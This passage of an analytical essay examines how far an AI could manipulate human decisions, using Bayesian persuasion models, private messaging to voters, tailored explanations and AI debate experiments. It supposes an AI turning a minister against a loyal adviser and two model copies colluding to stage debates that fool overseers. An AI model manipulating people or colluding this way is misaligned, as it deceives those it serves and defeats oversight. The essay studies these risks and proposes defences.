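If 30 members firmly oppose the proposal, the AI would have to raise everyone else's chance of voting yes to about 80 per cent to be 95 per cent sure of winning. Firm supporters have the opposite effect. With 40 firm votes on each side, the other 21 members decide the outcome, and the proposal passes about 83 per cent of the time.

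The voting rule matters too. If twelve jurors each have a 60 per cent chance of voting to convict, all twelve will do so only about once in 500 trials. Requiring several people to approve a decision therefore makes a persuader less likely to succeed, as long as those people don't all rely on the same AI.

### A limit on persuading a rational judge

Economists can calculate exactly how far a persuader could raise a perfectly rational listener's chance of agreeing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50 per cent likely.

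If the judge hears no evidence, she always acquits. If the evidence settles the matter, she convicts the 30 defendants in 100 who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better by ordering an investigation that is deliberately imprecise. He chooses its design in advance and must report honestly what it finds. His best design gives these results for every 100 defendants:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants |
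|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, it is right half the time, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 defendants in 100, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

No design can do better. Evidence will sometimes make a rational judge more confident of guilt and sometimes less, but her belief must average out at the 30 per cent she started with. Suppose she convicts in a share *q* of cases. She is at least 50 per cent sure in each of them, so those cases alone contribute at least 0.5 × *q* to her average belief. That contribution can't exceed 0.3, so *q* can't exceed 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 per cent. For anyone who would not already do what the persuader wants, the general rule is:

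highest chance of success = initial belief ÷ belief needed to act

If the minister thought there was a 10 per cent chance that her adviser was disloyal, and would dismiss him only if she were at least 80 per cent sure, an AI could get her to dismiss him at most 12.5 per cent of the time.

To steer a choice, a persuader must also be able to get either outcome. If the listener needs to be 50 per cent sure, the persuader can have a 95 per cent chance of getting whichever outcome is wanted only if her initial belief is between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent. A rational person's choice can therefore be a foregone conclusion only if she starts out almost exactly undecided. Even then, the facts make some difference. With the design that gets the prosecutor the most convictions, the judge convicts every guilty defendant but only 43 per cent of the innocent ones.

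In the laboratory experiment Wu and Ye report in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, persuaders chose imprecise evidence and listeners followed their suggestions, much as this theory predicts.

The limit also applies to a prosecutor who is free to lie. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if the listener is rational, no other form of communication would get the persuader a better result. A prosecutor who could lie would always say "guilty", so the judge would learn nothing.

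But the judge must know how the prosecutor produces his evidence. The minister doesn't know how her AI chooses what to show her, and if she mistakes one source for six, she can become far more certain than the evidence justifies. She could try to learn from the AI's record. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) studies a judge who has to estimate how often the prosecutor lies from a sample of his past reports. Surprisingly, she does best with a limited sample, probably because he could lie exactly as often as she would tolerate if she had perfect knowledge, while the risk of looking bad in a small sample makes him more careful.

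### Private messages to a group

Adding jurors does not by itself raise the 60 per cent limit. If 101 rational jurors with the same initial belief all saw the same investigation, they would all convict in the same 60 cases out of 100. The prosecutor could do much better by sending each juror a private report.

Suppose the prosecutor sends all 101 jurors a damaging report in the 30 cases where the defendant is guilty. In 59 of the 70 cases where the defendant is innocent, he picks 51 jurors at random and sends the damaging report only to them. Each juror then sees a damaging report in 30 guilty cases and, on average, just under 30 innocent ones. The report is right slightly more than half the time, so she votes to convict whenever she sees one. The majority convicts in 89 of the 100 cases.

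This works because the prosecutor sends false reports only to jurors whose votes he needs. It also depends on each juror voting on their own report alone. If the jurors compared reports, they could tell whether the defendant was guilty, because they all receive damaging reports only when the defendant is guilty. An AI that talks separately with every member of an assembly could use the same method, and the members could counter it by comparing what it told them.

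### Explaining the evidence as well

The judge in this theory interprets the evidence herself, but in practice people often need help with that, and a persuader can offer it. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies a listener who has already seen the evidence and hears a new explanation of it. She does not consider why the persuader chose that explanation, and she accepts it if, given her prior beliefs, it makes the evidence at least as likely as her own explanation did.

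They give the example of an investor who thinks that 20 per cent of managed funds are good and will buy one only if he is at least 50 per cent sure it is good. He believes that good funds have high returns in 75 per cent of years and bad ones in 25 per cent. High returns last year should therefore make him 43 per cent sure that a fund is good, so he won't buy it. If a broker told him that only good funds ever have high returns, he would reject the claim, because it implies that at most 20 per cent of funds have high returns in a year, while his own view implies 35 per cent. The broker could persuade him by saying that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them about 19 per cent of the time. This explains last year's returns as well as the investor's own view does, but makes him 57 per cent sure that the fund is good, so he buys it.

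Here the limit is on how sure the listener can become:

highest belief = initial belief ÷ how likely the listener thought the evidence was

If the investor had believed that only 10 per cent of funds were good, the broker could have made him at most 33 per cent sure and would have lost the sale. The formula also shows that a persuader can change beliefs most after a surprising event. Suppose the minister thinks it 10 per cent likely that her adviser is disloyal, then hears that he had dinner with a rival. If she had thought the dinner 50 per cent likely beforehand, an AI could make her at most 20 per cent sure of his disloyalty. If she had thought the dinner only 10 per cent likely, the AI could make her completely sure.

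A false explanation can keep its appeal for years. In his bestseller *Good to Great*, the business writer Jim Collins picked 11 companies that had beaten the stock market for 15 years and explained what they had in common. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that when the book came out, a real change at these companies explained their returns eight times better than luck did. Over nearly two decades afterwards, the companies did slightly worse than the market and luck became the better explanation, but the book still sold well.

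A persuader can go further by offering several explanations before the evidence arrives. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) describes a politician who tells voters that elections are fair and that they may be rigged. Supporters who expect him to win can accept the result as fair if he wins and as rigged if he loses. Either way they become more confident that he is the rightful winner, whereas the judge in the original theory could never become more confident whatever the evidence showed.

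Aina's results imply that the prosecutor can get a conviction every time. He tells the judge two stories about whether a witness will recognise the defendant. In the first, the witness would certainly recognise a guilty man and would wrongly recognise an innocent one 43 per cent of the time. In the second, a guilty man would have worn a disguise, so the witness would certainly fail to recognise him, but would also fail to recognise an innocent man 43 per cent of the time. If the witness recognises the defendant, the judge finds the first story more plausible. If not, she finds the second more plausible. Either way she is left 50 per cent sure of guilt, which is enough for her to convict. The prosecutor could also have secured an acquittal by persuading her that the witness's answer meant nothing, so her verdict was a foregone conclusion once he had chosen what to tell her.

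With two possible pieces of evidence, the method works only if the judge's initial belief in the defendant's guilt is at least half the level she needs to convict, which here means 25 per cent. She must also be too naive to notice that the two stories contradict each other, or to wonder why the prosecutor is offering both. If she already has her own view of what the witness's answer would mean, the prosecutor can sway her less.

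### Hard to find, easy to check

A persuader also has to find the right message. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) studies a persuader who has a collection of facts and looks for a selection that would raise a listener's belief in some claim above a given level. Finding such a selection is much harder than checking whether one works, which anyone can do quickly, because each new fact can change what the others mean. For example, a large payment to an adviser may look suspicious, then innocent if he had just sold his house, then suspicious again if the buyer was a lobbyist.

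Wojtowicz proves that the problem is NP-complete, so a solution is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly. In the worst case, the work can grow exponentially with the number of facts. Thirty facts allow about a billion possible selections, and 60 allow about a billion billion.

This helps explain why law, politics and advertising employ so many skilled people, and why a listener might accept someone else's case when she could have looked at the same facts herself. It also means more computing power doesn't guarantee that an AI will find the best possible message, even if it knows exactly how the listener thinks. But the proof concerns the hardest cases. Wojtowicz points out that cherry-picking is sometimes easy, as when each fact is a separate measurement and the persuader can report only the high ones. An AI can also persuade someone without finding the best possible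 message.

The difficulty also affects the defence. The minister can check the case against her adviser fairly easily, but she may never find the selection of facts that would answer it, so she needs somebody else to look.

### What rival persuaders reveal

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) asked in *Competition in Persuasion* whether rival persuaders leave people better informed. In slides for a talk on the subject, they noted that political and legal thinkers have long assumed so, and gave adversarial courts, media ownership rules and the First Amendment as examples. They found that, in general, competition can leave people better or worse informed. It reliably reveals at least as much as collusion would if, roughly speaking, each persuader can add any information to what the others have revealed.

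A defence lawyer who can order her own tests meets this condition. Of the 60 defendants whom the judge would convict after the prosecutor's investigation, 30 are innocent. The lawyer can gain by ordering tests that identify them, and the judge then convicts only the 30 who are guilty. When Wu and Ye added a second persuader to their experiment, the two together revealed more than one had alone. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) analyses rivals who each want a customer to choose their own proposal. Each rival reveals more as the number of rivals grows, and with unlimited rivals they reveal everything.

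Competition works less well when rivals offer explanations. According to Schwartzstein and Sunderam, competition favours explanations that make the evidence look unsurprising, and unsurprising evidence gives people little reason to change their minds. In their model of a trial, a jury that is open to any interpretation reaches the same verdict it would have reached without the evidence. This would protect the minister from an AI trying to turn her against a loyal adviser she trusted, but it would also protect a disloyal adviser.

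The order of the arguments can matter too, which gives an advantage to whoever sets it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that if the prosecutor speaks first and the jurors have time to absorb his story, the defence may be unable to win them back. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), by contrast, found that the second speaker tended to win debates between AI models. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory is about stories that jurors have already absorbed, whereas the second speaker in a short debate can answer a rival's points while they are fresh.

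### Experiments with AI debate

Researchers have proposed using debates between AI systems to help people supervise models that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. Experiments with these debates also show how much an opponent protects people from a persuasive AI.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. Participants either questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers, or consulted a single copy that argued for the right answer about half the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 and little-known scientific subjects, and arranged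 for about half of their judges to start with the wrong general idea about the subject.

| Experiment | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two AIs debating | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One AI adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two AIs debating | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

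A single adviser can have large effects in both directions that are not visible in the average. In the COVID-19 experiment, an adviser arguing for the wrong answer talked people out of the right one about half the time. In the combined published results, people finished with the right answer in about 84 per cent of sessions when the adviser argued for it, and in about 37 per cent when it argued against it. The adviser's side therefore determined roughly 47 answers in 100, far more than the 16 in 100 in the policy experiments by Chen and colleagues, probably because few people knew enough about the COVID-19 claims to resist.

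A second AI gave people considerable protection. People with mainstream views went from a correct judgement to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of sessions with a single adviser and 8.6 per cent of sessions with a debate. But the debates were far from reliable, since more than four in ten judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues chose the wrong one of two answers after hearing both sides.

Groups did somewhat better. When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' votes, giving some more weight than others, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion was riskier, because in panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. In diverse panels the pattern reversed.

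Weaker AI judges gained less consistently. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain part of the difference. In its experiments, one AI proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem and another criticised it. The critic helped in three of five pairings of stronger models with weaker judges. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge tended to report the critic's disagreement without testing it. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism added almost nothing.

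If this holds for people, the minister needs one independent critic that is better than she is at finding errors, rather than long debates between AIs. She has to check the critic's objections herself.

### Whether societies push back

Some people expect society to defend itself without organised debate because they think power works like an efficient market, in which others soon notice and counter any easy advantage. Unlike software, where a flaw stays open until someone fixes it, people can become suspicious of strange events before they understand them. The many users who tried to bribe or pressure the Manifold writer met this kind of resistance, since each side's efforts prompted more from the other.

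*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports that eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to little more than one person in 100 changing sides on an evenly divided question. One open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. A company might therefore have to persuade people openly to have a large effect, which would make regulation easier and a backlash from customers more likely.

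Backlash is a better defence against a campaign to persuade many people than against an attempt to sway a single decision. If an AI approaches thousands of people, any of them might notice and warn others, but an AI that needs only one signature may get it before anybody becomes suspicious. Societies also don't always adapt in time, as the rise of Lenin and Bonaparte shows, though an AI could not count on the same result.

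Debate also protects people only if the debaters really oppose each other. The debaters in these experiments argued against each other because the researchers told them to. Two copies of a model with a shared hidden goal could stage convincing debates in which the better case always lost. Using models from different companies would make this less likely, but not if both models had learned from the same corrupted data.

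The opponents also need comparable abilities. When a defence lawyer can't afford any tests, the competition no longer meets the condition for informing the judge. An adviser who answers an AI's accusations without an AI of his own faces a similar disadvantage, because even the coached debaters tested by Hackenburg and colleagues moved opinions about 4 points less than the AI did. If everyone had equally good systems, their efforts might largely cancel out, but a company or government with a much better one could make its case faster than anyone else could check it.

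Finally, the other side's case has to reach the person who decides. Even an excellent AI won't help the adviser if the minister's own AI summarises his defence before she reads it, which is another reason to require her to hear him in person.
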